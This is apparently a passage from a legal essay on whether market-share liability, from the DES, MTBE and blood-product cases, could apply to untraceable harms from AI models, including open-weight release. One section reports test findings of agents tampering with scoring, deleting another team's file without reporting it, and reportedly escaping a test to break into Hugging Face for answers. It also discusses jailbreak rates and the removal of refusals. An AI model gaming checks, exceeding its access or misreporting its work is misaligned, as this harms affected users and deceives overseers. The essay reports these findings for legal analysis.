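Wisconsin's legislature wanted the new law to cover past injuries. In *Gibson v. American Cyanamid* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to an existing lead paint claim because Wisconsin's constitution protected the plaintiff's right to continue under the old rule. A legislature may therefore be able to end a court's new doctrine only for future cases.

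### Blood products and blended petrol

Hawaii's highest court, like Wisconsin's, extended the rule beyond DES. In *Smith v. Cutter Biological* (1991), it allowed a claim by a man with haemophilia who had contracted HIV from a blood-clotting product. Each manufacturer collected plasma from different donors and used its own process, so the products were less alike than DES pills. The court held each company liable only for its own share, based on national sales, and let companies clear themselves. A federal court in Illinois had refused a similar claim three years earlier.

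In *State v. Exxon Mobil* (2015), New Hampshire's highest court upheld a market-share judgment over MTBE, a petrol additive that had polluted the state's groundwater. Petrol from different refiners mixes in pipelines and storage tanks, so nobody could tell whose petrol had leaked from a given tank. The jury put Exxon Mobil's share of the state's petrol at 28.94 per cent, and the company owed $236 million.

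Market-share liability suits water pollution from leaking petrol tanks better than it suited DES, because petrol from different refiners is blended. Each DES pill came from one company, so the other companies that pay did not cause that injury. A leaking tank may contain petrol from many refiners, each of which supplied part of what polluted the water. The harm is then partly combined, and market share can be used to estimate how much each company contributed.

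Courts still disagree about the rule. In 2025 a federal court in New York refused to apply it to the petrol additive MTBE under Pennsylvania law. In 2019 another federal court predicted that Maryland would accept it for blended petrol, although Maryland's highest court rejects market-share liability for asbestos. The result for a plaintiff with blended petrol in her well may therefore depend as much on her state as on the evidence.

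### Whether tort law only repairs wrongs between two parties

Many of these refusals rest on the idea that tort law exists to repair a wrong that one particular person did to another. Philosophers call this corrective justice, and Ernest Weinrib is its best-known modern defender in tort theory. On this view, the state can fine a company for endangering the public, but the company owes damages only to the person it wronged. The Illinois court likewise held that a plaintiff must prove that the defendant breached a duty owed to her in particular.

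This objection has force in the case of Company C, which had 10 per cent of the DES market. There is a 90 per cent chance that C's pills never reached the plaintiff's mother. If they did not, C did the plaintiff no wrong, and a court that makes it pay her $100,000 is using it as a source of money.

One reply is that creating the risk was itself the wrong. The law professor Glen Robinson made an argument of this kind, writing that damages under market-share liability would equal the risk each company created. The Illinois court considered his argument and answered that creating a risk is not enough for liability. It is also unclear, if risk is the wrong, why the healthy daughters of women who took DES should receive nothing, since the risk was the same. The risk argument can explain New York's rule, but accepting it means giving up the idea of a wrong between two parties.

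The torts scholar Mark Geistfeld has a reply closer to ordinary law. Each careless company argues that another careless company probably caused the injury. If a court accepts this defence from one company, it has to accept it from all of them, and the plaintiff loses even when she has proved that one of them injured her. Under the hunting case, defendants already cannot escape liability by blaming each other in this way. Market-share liability applies the same principle, but each defendant pays less.

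This is a good answer when the plaintiff has sued companies that together held most of the market, because she can then show that one of them probably injured her. It does not justify suing a single company with 10 per cent of sales, or New York's refusal to let companies clear themselves. A company that proves it made red pills when the mother took white ones is not relying on anyone else's carelessness.

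The other promising reply builds on California's argument that, over many cases, each company pays about what it would pay with perfect records. If C's pills injured 10 of 100 women who each lost $1 million, C owes $10 million and pays $10 million. If every maker is in court, each woman also receives the full $1 million she is due. Some of C's money goes to women injured by other companies' pills, because nobody knows which women C's pills injured.

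A strict believer in corrective justice can still object that the payments do not match the individual wrongs. But without the payments, C keeps $10 million it certainly owes and 10 women go without money they are certainly due, which seems an even worse result under corrective justice.

The Illinois court called it "illusory" to expect a company's payments to match the harm it caused, and they won't match if many states refuse market-share liability. If only some states adopt the rule, C will pay less than $10 million, which is unfair to the women in the other states. C has little reason to complain, because it should still pay no more than it owes overall, provided that the sales figures are about right and it can clear itself where the evidence allows.

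## Whether AI models are interchangeable, and how shares could be measured

Courts that refuse to apply market-share liability to a product usually say that it is not fungible, meaning that one maker's units are not interchangeable with another's. They rarely explain how the units must be alike. Rostron found that judges use "fungible" in three senses: products can serve the same purpose, have the same physical composition or carry the same risk. He argues that only equal risk makes sales a fair way to divide liability. The other kinds of similarity matter because they make a product hard to trace.

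Leading AI models are close substitutes for many everyday tasks, and their answers can be hard to tell apart. But their measured behaviour differs so much that assuming they pose equal risk seems unwise.

### Same use, same make-up and same risk

Pharmacists treated one maker's DES as a substitute for another's, and AI models are similarly interchangeable for ordinary writing. Any of the leading models could produce the script that cost the pensioner her savings, and if one refuses, a fraudster can try another. Fewer models can do harder tasks, and perhaps only a few could find an unknown flaw in a bank's software. The list of possible suppliers therefore depends on what the wrongdoer needed.

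Rostron illustrates physical likeness with two brands of cola, which are easy to tell apart in their cans, may look identical in a glass, and are easy to tell apart again in a laboratory. Independently trained models have different weights, so an investigator who has the files can distinguish them. A victim usually has only some text, which is more like the cola in the glass. In place of laboratory tests, the victim would have to rely on style detectors, which often confuse one company's model with another's.

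The DES rule worked because a milligram of DES carried the same risk whoever made it. Even so, the risk per pill varied, because the pills came in different doses.

Courts have been inconsistent about allowing such adjustments. One let a claim over the petrol additive MTBE proceed although its concentration in petrol ranged from 2 to 15 per cent. Another refused a claim over benzene because its concentration in petrol ranged from zero to 5 per cent. In *Wheeler v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1992), a California appeal court accepted brake pads containing 40 to 60 per cent asbestos as close enough to equal. Two years later, another judge of that court wrote that any variation was too much.

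AI models have no common ingredient that a court could weigh in this way, so comparing the danger of two models requires comparing what they do.

### Lior's case for market-share liability

Lior thinks the doctrine suits AI well because different companies deploy similar algorithms and a few giant, mostly American companies dominate the industry. She also expects some harms to appear only years later, as they did with DES. Her examples include AI-assisted gene editing and facial recognition errors that nobody notices for a long time. Her moral argument is that companies in such an industry learn from each other's products and work to the same safety standards, so all of them are partly responsible when a flawed product reaches the market.

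The argument from delay is sound for the harms she lists, since logs are lost and memories fade. A draft of the Restatement (Third) of Torts went further and suggested that only products with a long delay before injury create this kind of problem, which seems too narrow. Rostron notes that shooting victims often cannot identify the gun's maker because the criminal leaves with the gun. The pensioner is in a similar position, because although the fraud against her came to light quickly, the fraudster kept whatever would have shown which model he used.

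Lior's point about concentration describes the large hosted services fairly well, but not open models. In 2025 a single public ranking on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 2,000 of them. Many are adaptations of a smaller number of originals. Still, a fraudster who wants to avoid leaving logs will choose from that list.

She asserts that the companies' algorithms are similar but does not measure how similar they are. Even similar methods need not produce similar risks. Two developers can train the same kind of network on much the same text but put very different amounts of work into making it safe, just as two factories can make brake pads by the same process but use different amounts of asbestos. Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence on both points.

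### Models often make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. Matching right answers would have been weak evidence of similarity, because two good models agree whenever both are correct. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

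Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. This helps Lior, because it suggests that leading models may be growing more alike. However, random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study, compares how similar forecasting errors are among AI models and among people. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The result barely changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3, but that range comes from separate research, so the size of the gap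 is approximate.

The pensioner's script was open-ended writing, for which there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model. They compared the answers by converting them into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. When asked to advertise a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

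Some of that similarity comes from answering the same prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to one prompt with clearly different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level that the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. The earlier study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so the shared prompt does not explain all of the similarity. Neither study collected human answers, but Kim and colleagues cite a separate study of creative tasks, which found that models resembled each other much more than people did.

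These studies therefore give fairly strong evidence that models err in similar ways, but they don't measure how often each model causes harm, which a court needs to know to divide liability. Suppose model A gives dangerous advice on 20 of 10,000 health questions, and model B gives the same advice on those 20 and dangerous advice on another 180. The two models agree whenever both are wrong, yet B gives dangerous advice ten times as often. Similarly, if B's forecast errors were always twice A's, the correlation between their errors would still be 1.

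Similar outputs make it harder to trace a text to its source, which strengthens the case for giving victims an alternative to ordinary proof. But the similarity does not establish that market share is the right way to divide liability.

### Models cheat at very different rates

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how models behave in safety tests. One test measures how often agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

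The table gives the results for seven of the 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
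| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a court would have to assess each model's risk separately instead of assigning one level to the company. InternetUA also reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Zhipu and Moonshot were among the worst performers, which matters because open models probably account for much of the harm that nobody can trace.

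The size of the gap between models also depends on the danger, so no single safety score could serve for every kind of lawsuit. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. When testers tried to trick the two models into helping with chemical weapons, Neon's safeguards failed about four times as often as Astra's, in 5.7 per cent of attempts compared with 1.4. For biological weapons they failed about twice as often, in 6.2 per cent of attempts compared with 2.9.

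A different test produced a much smaller spread. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported on cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where models had to stay within set rules. The rates for five models ran from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). All five came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may partly explain the smaller spread. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor checking for cheating may have missed some.

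A single model's rate of cheating can also vary. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A company that runs agents in large teams may therefore see far more cheating than one that runs the same model alone. The deployer chooses how to run the agents, so a court that put all the extra risk on the developer would be holding it liable for the deployer's decision.

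### Why a cheating rate is not an injury rate

Most cheating in a test hurts nobody, but the same conduct could do damage elsewhere. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Cheating has also affected outsiders. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

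Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that cheating when the stakes are low is a warning about settings where they are higher. Research that Anthropic carried out in August 2026 offers some support, finding that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This is a good reason to avoid a model that cheats often, but a court could not work out from it how many people the model injures.

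An agent that cheats less often could even cause more injuries. Suppose agent A cheats on 1 per cent of tasks and one in ten instances of its cheating injures someone, while agent B cheats on 10 per cent of tasks but only one instance in a thousand injures anyone. Over a million tasks, A causes 1,000 injuries and B causes 100.

Reports from users give a rough idea of how much misbehaviour does real damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 incidents, taken from public posts and sorted by an AI classifier according to type and severity. About 41 per cent involved no real damage, 38 per cent a recoverable loss, 17 per cent a real cost and 3 per cent severe harm. Only 6 per cent involved the kind of cheating that Gray Swan tests, while 43 per cent involved an agent doing more than the user wanted. Nobody has verified the reports,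 and people who post about AI agents on programmers' websites are hardly typical users. The collection is mainly useful as a reminder that a cheating test covers a small part of what goes wrong.

Cheating is almost irrelevant to the pensioner's case, because a model that writes a fraud script on request is doing what its user asked. A more useful test would measure how often each model agrees to write such scripts and how persuasive the scripts are. This fits Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which defines a safety test as one that measures whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be.

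### What a market share would count

Sales of DES were hard to reconstruct, but it was clear what counted as a sale. An AI company's market share depends heavily on what the court counts. Suppose a market has three suppliers. Two offer hosted models, one at a high price and one at a low price, and the third gives its weights away. The figures are for one month.

| Supplier | Revenue | Users | Tokens written | Share by revenue | Share by users | Share by tokens |
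|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive hosted model | $10 million | 1 million | 1 trillion | 71% | 10% | 10% |
| Cheap hosted model | $4 million | 6 million | 4 trillion | 29% | 60% | 40% |
| Open-weight model | $0 | 3 million | 5 trillion | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Revenue is the easiest figure to check because companies keep accounts, but here it assigns no share to the model that produces half of the writing. It would also ignore the free users of a hosted model. Counting users would include them, but it would give the same weight to a student who asks three questions a week as to a fraud gang that sends a million.

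Counting tokens comes closer to measuring exposure to risk, at least for harmful text. It still assigns smaller shares to models that write briefly, and it can inflate the shares of the many models that now write long hidden reasoning before a short answer. For an agent that handles bank accounts, the number of tasks would probably be a better measure. The MTBE case suggests a general approach of counting whichever unit is most closely tied to the danger. In the pensioner's case, that would be the number of persuasive scripts each model wrote for strangers to read aloud, which nobody now counts.

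With open weights, even the total amount of use is unknown. Download counts are a poor measure of it, because one person may download a model, try it once and delete it, while another runs it on a thousand machines. People can also get copies from each other. The number of copies in use would be a better guide, but developers receive no data from private copies. A real court would therefore not have the figure of 5 trillion tokens in the table. If the court left out the open model, the two hosted suppliers' shares by tokens would double, to 20 and 80 per cent.

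The public data are partial. Companies announce revenue or user numbers, often using their own definitions. Hugging Face displays download counts for the models it carries, and OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. Neither count includes use of a company's own app or of a copy the user already has.

Jiang and colleagues sorted 37,426 GPT-4 queries from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, by purpose. Of the queries without a single right answer, 58 per cent asked for creative writing. A court could order a sample of each provider's logs to be sorted in the same way, which would give a much better estimate of the relevant use than total tokens. Hosted providers generally charge business customers by the token, so their token totals should be far easier to establish than DES sales from the 1950s.

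Frequent model updates make it harder to choose a date for measuring shares. The DES formula stayed the same for decades, whereas Gray Swan's five newest model reports are dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Frequent updates help the pensioner if she knows the day of her phone call, because models released later could not have written the script, but they hurt victims of delayed harm. Someone who learns in 2036 that a facial recognition error ruined a job application in 2026 may not know which month the error happened, and the shares may have changed completely within that year.

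A court would also have to decide whether use of a modified model counts towards the share of the original developer or of whoever modified it. If thousands of people adapt one open model, counting all their use towards the original developer keeps the list of defendants workable, but makes that developer liable for dangers other people may have added. Counting each adaptation separately is fairer in theory, but the victim would then have to claim tiny shares from thousands of people, most of whom she will never find.

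### Weighting use by risk

Rostron thinks courts should stop asking whether products are fungible and ask whether they can estimate each maker's contribution to the danger. Market share is then just the simplest case, in which every unit is equally risky. Where risks differ, the same idea leads to this formula:

**A developer's payment = damages × (its use × its harm rate) ÷ (the sum of use × harm rate for all developers)**

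Suppose developer A has 70 per cent of the use and its model causes one harm per million uses, while B has 30 per cent of the use and its model causes ten. A's weight is 70 × 1 = 70 and B's is 30 × 10 = 300, for a total of 370. If the pensioner lost $100,000, A would pay 70/370 of that, or about $19,000, and B would pay about $81,000. If shares were based on use alone, A would pay $70,000 and B $30,000.

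Over many cases, the weighted shares match the harm each developer's model caused. In 100 million uses, A's model causes 70 harms and B's causes 300. If each harm causes a loss of $100,000, A pays a total of $7 million, which equals the damage its model did. Shares based on use alone would charge A $25.9 million.

Weighting also addresses the complaint that market-share liability gives companies too little reason to be careful. In the earlier example of ten makers that each caused $10 million of untraceable harm, the one that halved its harm saved only $500,000. Under Rostron's approach, its weight would fall with its harm rate, so it would owe 5/95 of the $95 million total, or $5 million, and save $5 million. This works only if the court's measure tracks actual harm. If the measure is a test score, a developer has a reason to improve the score, and Anthropic notes that researchers have repeatedly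 found AI tests easy to game. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which helps prevent one form of gaming.

### Where the harm rates would come from

Rostron suggests three sources for the weights. A court could use the makers' own test data, as a lower New Jersey court proposed for vaccines. It could hear expert testimony on how much more dangerous a brake pad with 60 per cent asbestos is than one with 40 per cent. Or it could look at injuries that investigators have traced to a maker and assume the untraced ones follow the same pattern.

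The draft Restatement accepted that risk-adjusted shares might be attractive in theory but doubted that they were practical, because even plain market shares were already costly to administer. Rostron replies that courts have rarely examined the idea before rejecting it, and that tort law requires only a reasonable approximation in other areas.

Rough weights can be better than none. In the example above, A's correct share is 19 per cent. If the court thought B's model was only three times as dangerous, A would pay 44 per cent, which is wrong but much closer than the 70 per cent it would pay without weights. The risk of error is greater when a test exaggerates a small difference. If B's model were only 1.5 times as dangerous, A's correct share would be 61 per cent, but a court relying on a test that showed a tenfold gap would charge A 19 per cent.

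Tests can exaggerate in this way, as Rostron's discussion of cigarettes shows. Since 1968 the Federal Trade Commission has used a machine to measure how much tar and nicotine each brand gives off. Smokers who switch to "low tar" brands puff harder, smoke for longer or cover the holes in the filter, so the real difference in risk between brands is much smaller than the machine's readings indicate.

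People who want to misuse AI can adapt too, by trying repeatedly. Gray Swan's chemical weapons figures, 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, give the chance of getting past the safeguards in one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 76 per cent chance of at least one success against Astra and nearly 100 per cent against Neon. The ratio between the two models' figures would fall from about 4 to about 1.3. Providers could restore some of the difference by suspending users who keep trying, but only for hosted models.

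Traced injuries avoid this problem because they reflect real use. Rostron's best example is guns, of which the federal firearms bureau traced more than 240,000 in the 2002 fiscal year. Rifles and shotguns made up more than half of the guns sold but less than a quarter of those traced, so market share would have been a bad guide to their use in crime. Critics objected that police might select unusual guns for tracing. Rostron answered that fifty major cities submitted every crime gun they recovered for tracing, and that even a failed trace identifies the manufacturer because its name is on the gun.

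AI-written text usually doesn't identify the model's developer, and the cases that investigators manage to trace could be very unrepresentative of the rest. Suppose hosted models write the scripts for 600 frauds and open models write them for 400. Investigators use logs to trace 60 per cent of the hosted cases, or 360, but trace only 10 per cent of the open ones, or 40. Hosted models then account for 90 per cent of the traced frauds but only 40 per cent of the 600 untraced ones. If a court divided liability for the untraced frauds in the same proportions as the traced ones, it would charge hosted developers more than twice what they should pay. The court could correct for this if it knew what percentage of cases investigators trace for each type of model, but that is hard to estimate when the untraced cases leave no evidence of their source.

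Rostron accepts that no weighting will help when only one or a few makers' products have the defect, since the other makers did nothing wrong. Rostron says the same of cases where there is serious doubt about whether the product caused the harm at all, as when a human might have written the script.

Large differences in safety also make it harder for plaintiffs to win, because a claim of this kind, like one under alternative liability, can fail if even one supplier was blameless. Rostron observes that if the New Jersey family had failed to prove a defect in Eli Lilly's apparently safer vaccine, all the makers should have escaped liability. The more AI models differ, the more likely it is that one of the pensioner's four suppliers took reasonable care. A careful developer with complete logs could remove this obstacle by proving that its model did not write the script. The publisher of a careful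 open model has no such records, so its presence among the four could defeat her claim.

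## Open-weight release as a wrong and as a cause

Market-share liability relaxes only the requirement to prove which company's product did the harm. The plaintiff still has to prove that the companies acted wrongfully, so one blameless supplier can seriously complicate a claim. The argument that a careless company should bear the loss rather than an innocent victim does not apply to a company that was careful.

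DES plaintiffs could largely meet this condition with the same evidence against every maker. The makers sold the same compound for the same use, so proof that the drug was dangerous, and that a reasonable company would have discovered the danger, counted against nearly all of them. The pensioner would need separate evidence against each of the four suppliers, about the version of its model available on the day of the phone call. One supplier may have run no fraud tests, another may have run them and ignored the results, a third may have published its weights without considering how easily a stranger could remove the safeguards, and the fourth may have done everything the pensioner could reasonably expect. If she has a 70 per cent chance of winning each dispute, and the outcomes are independent, her chance of winning all four is about 24 per cent.

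Published standards could make this easier. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry some legal weight because American courts consider what was reasonable, not just what was common. The pensioner could then judge all four suppliers by the same standard, though she would still need each company's internal records to show that the company failed to meet it.

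It is less clear that one careful supplier should defeat the whole claim, as Rostron thought in the vaccine case. That result makes sense under the hunting rule, where any defendant might have to pay for the whole loss, but it is harder to defend when liability is several. If the careful supplier is the smallest, with 10 per cent of the market, there is a 90 per cent chance that a careless supplier's model wrote the script. A court could dismiss the claim against the careful supplier, leave the other shares at 40, 30 and 20 per cent, and award the pensioner $90,000 of a $100,000 loss. No company would pay for more than its own share of the risk. But if careful suppliers held more than half of the market, she could not show that anyone had probably wronged her, and her claim should fail.

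### Whether giving a model away excuses carelessness

Publishers of open weights usually charge nothing for them. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that this does not protect the publishers from liability, and compares the common assumption that it does to charitable immunity, a doctrine that courts have largely abandoned.

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), an earlier article on open-source software, recounts that in 1876 Massachusetts first excused charities from liability for their carelessness, and that about forty states had followed by 1938. Most of them reversed course from the 1940s onwards. Liability insurance had become easier to buy, and judges saw no good reason why a charity should escape liability when a charitable individual would not.

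Legislators then worried that people would stop donating food. California passed a law protecting donors in 1977, and within ten years every state had one. None of these laws gave donors complete immunity. California's law still allowed claims for gross negligence, and some states kept liability for ordinary negligence. A 1996 federal law protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, but not if they are grossly negligent or cause harm intentionally. Blood donors must generally take reasonable care too. Choi concludes that donated code deserves similar treatment.

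The comparison is persuasive on immunity, but legislatures also lowered the standard of care for donors in the food laws. If they did the same for open weights, the pensioner would have to prove gross negligence by publishers of open models and ordinary negligence by everyone else, which would make a pooled claim much harder.

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) also argues that open and proprietary systems should meet the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Atkinson used to be a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and uses the institute as a main example.

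Liability also depends on the branch of law. Products liability covers people who sell or commercially distribute a product. Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly doesn't cover a developer that publishes weights with no commercial motive. It arguably does cover a developer that gives its model away to increase demand for something else it sells. Negligence law covers both developers unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer releases an open model that encourages self-harm, having never tested properly for that behaviour, and a teenager downloads it. The family could sue for negligence whether or not the developer hoped to profit.

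Open licences normally disclaim all liability, but the pensioner never accepted a licence, so its terms probably do not bind her. Because she lost only money, a bigger obstacle is the limit on claims for purely economic loss, which generally protects software developers too, as Musser notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025). A hospital patient hurt after a cyberattack would be in a better position.

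### Openness by component

In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to dividing AI into open and closed. They split a system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. A developer can open some of these and close others, and the risks depend on which ones are open. Publishing test results helps outsiders find faults. Publishing weights also lets them study the model, but the developer can never take the weights back.

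Nobel and colleagues argue that liability law currently rewards the wrong choices. A developer that publishes powerful weights is hard to trace and can say that it had no control over what happened next, while one that publishes its safety tests gives plaintiffs evidence to use against it. Nobel and colleagues therefore want the law to penalise reckless distribution of dangerous components and protect developers that disclose information needed for auditing.

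This would make the pensioner's claim more precise. She could allege that the developer published the weights of a model it knew was unusually good at deceiving old people, or that it did no fraud tests before publication. Alleging only that it released an open model would not identify a careless act. Each allegation would need different evidence, and a developer might be at fault on one but not the other.

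### The case for open release

The strongest reason to be slow to call open release careless is that much of its benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Outside researchers can look inside the model, which they usually cannot do through a programming interface, so open weights are valuable for safety research, including studies of how models work. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to another company. Nobel and colleagues cite research in which Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, performed about as well as leading proprietary AI at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital.

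People also adapt these models on a large scale. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports more than 38,000 published derivatives of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The commentary argues that if the best models stay behind paywalls, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few companies for technology they cannot inspect or control. Ramakrishnan adds that open release may weaken monopoly power and spread American models abroad.

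Liability would also fall unevenly. Publishers of open weights have no control over them after release, so they would automatically fail a standard of care based on what hosted providers do. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warned in a 2023 brief that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. Small teams often lack the reserves or insurance to survive a lawsuit, even one they would win, and if they stop publishing, the largest companies gain.

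Market-share liability could make this worse. Suppose open and hosted models together cause 1,000 untraceable frauds of $10,000 each, and one open model accounts for half of the relevant use. Its developer would owe $5 million for a model that earned it nothing. The developer has no usage logs that could clear it, and it cannot raise its prices to cover the cost.

Some groups would therefore ask less of open developers. According to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024), the advocacy group Public Knowledge told a US government agency that developers of closed models should bear greater responsibilities, perhaps with a safe harbour for those that follow testing and certification procedures. The think tank R Street instead wanted the rules to treat open and closed models alike.

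There are good replies to parts of this case. Meta and Alibaba are not small developers. Atkinson finds little evidence that open generative AI benefits society more than proprietary AI does, and thinks that supporters of openness underestimate deliberate misuse. But a court deciding a negligence claim can weigh the benefits of one release against its risks without choosing between openness and safety in general. A small university team publishing a modest model would have a much easier defence than a large company publishing one that can be used to attack power stations.

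The public benefits of open-weight release are a strong defence against the claim that a developer should never have published its weights. They are little defence against the claim that it should have spent a week testing the model first, because it could have run the tests and still published.

Plaintiffs can more easily prove that a developer was careless in training a model than in releasing its weights, but it is harder to prove that the careless training caused the harm. Suppose the pensioner shows that the developer should have trained its model to refuse requests for fraud scripts. The developer can reply that the fraudster would have removed the refusals. If she argues instead that the developer should have kept the weights private, the developer can't make that reply, but she has to persuade a jury that publishing them was unreasonable despite its benefits to the public.

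### Modifiers, hosts and users

Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with fraud. A stranger trains the refusals away and uploads the altered copy to a public website, and a fraudster downloads it and uses it against the pensioner. The developer will point out that three other parties acted after it did, and that the last of them committed a crime. Lawyers call a later act a superseding cause if it cuts off an earlier party's liability. Whether it does usually depends on whether the earlier party should have foreseen that kind of act.

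The developer could hardly claim to be surprised that someone removed the refusals, since Ramakrishnan reports that researchers have not yet built safeguards that reliably withstand removal. If the model could already write persuasive fraud scripts, the modifier only exposed an ability the developer had put there.

Liability is different if the modifier created the danger. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. If the model misdiagnoses a patient, the university may be liable, but the original developer should not be, unless it had reason to expect careless work. Courts have taken a similar view of companies that supply sound components to a manufacturer whose finished product is defective.

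Many real modifications fall between these two cases. Nobel and colleagues mention WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails that criminals built on the open model GPT-J. GPT-J had a general ability to write, which the criminals adapted for this purpose. A plaintiff would have to show how much of the harmful ability GPT-J had before the criminals modified it, perhaps by testing the original model on the same requests.

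A California bill would have reduced this uncertainty for the most powerful models. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model, or a derivative of one, that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Lawfare. The governor vetoed it in 2024. One objection to the bill was that a developer cannot control what other people do to published weights.

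The next party is the website that stores the altered copy. American law has long given online services broad protection from liability for what their users do, but Choi notes that this protection has begun to erode and argues that sites hosting code may deserve an exception because the risks are so high. Choi sees substantial evidence that requiring contributors to identify themselves would deter attacks carried out through poisoned code. Such a rule would also give the pensioner the modifier's name. In *Code as Content*, a case study of the code-hosting site GitHub, Cheng (2025) cautions that lawmakers writing rules on user content do not adequately consider how open-source platforms work.

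A host that runs the altered model for paying customers is in a weaker legal position than one that only stores the file, because it can see what customers ask for and stop serving them. Between these two is the hobbyist who builds a downloaded model into a free app. Ramakrishnan worries that if courts extended products liability to non-commercial release, the doctrine would also apply to this hobbyist, because it normally covers everyone in the chain of distribution. Under negligence law, the hobbyist would be liable only for failing to take reasonable care.

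The fraudster's crime does not automatically protect anyone earlier in the chain of causes from liability. If conduct was careless because it risked a particular crime, that crime is no defence when it happens. In 2008, Florida's highest court used similar reasoning to hold that a laboratory storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

Courts are more protective of ordinary commerce, and have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan would protect a developer from liability if its model taught someone to program and he later used that skill to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A model that writes personalised fraud scripts on request is further from ordinary commerce, though a script for a stranger to read aloud can look very similar to one for a legitimate sales call.

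Some people in the industry want a much simpler rule, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that liability should attach to particular applications, not to the models underneath them. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should never be liable for enabling misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but leaves open exactly how far their duty should go. Ng's rule has some appeal when a deployer added the danger and can pay for the harm. But in the pensioner's case there is no deployer, and the police have not found the fraudster.

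### Brand-name labels and generic copies

*T.H. v. Novartis*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2017, may be the closest precedent for holding a developer liable for someone else's copy. In 2007, a woman pregnant with twins took generic terbutaline, an asthma drug, to prevent early labour. The twins later sued Novartis, alleging that the drug had injured their brains before birth. Novartis had made only the brand-name version, Brethine, and had sold its rights to it in 2001.

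The court allowed the claim to proceed. Under federal law, a generic drug has to carry the same warnings as the brand-name original, and its maker cannot change them on its own. Novartis could therefore foresee that a careless omission from its own label would also leave people who took the generic unwarned. The court also held, by four votes to three, that selling the rights to the drug did not end Novartis's responsibility for omissions from when it controlled the label.

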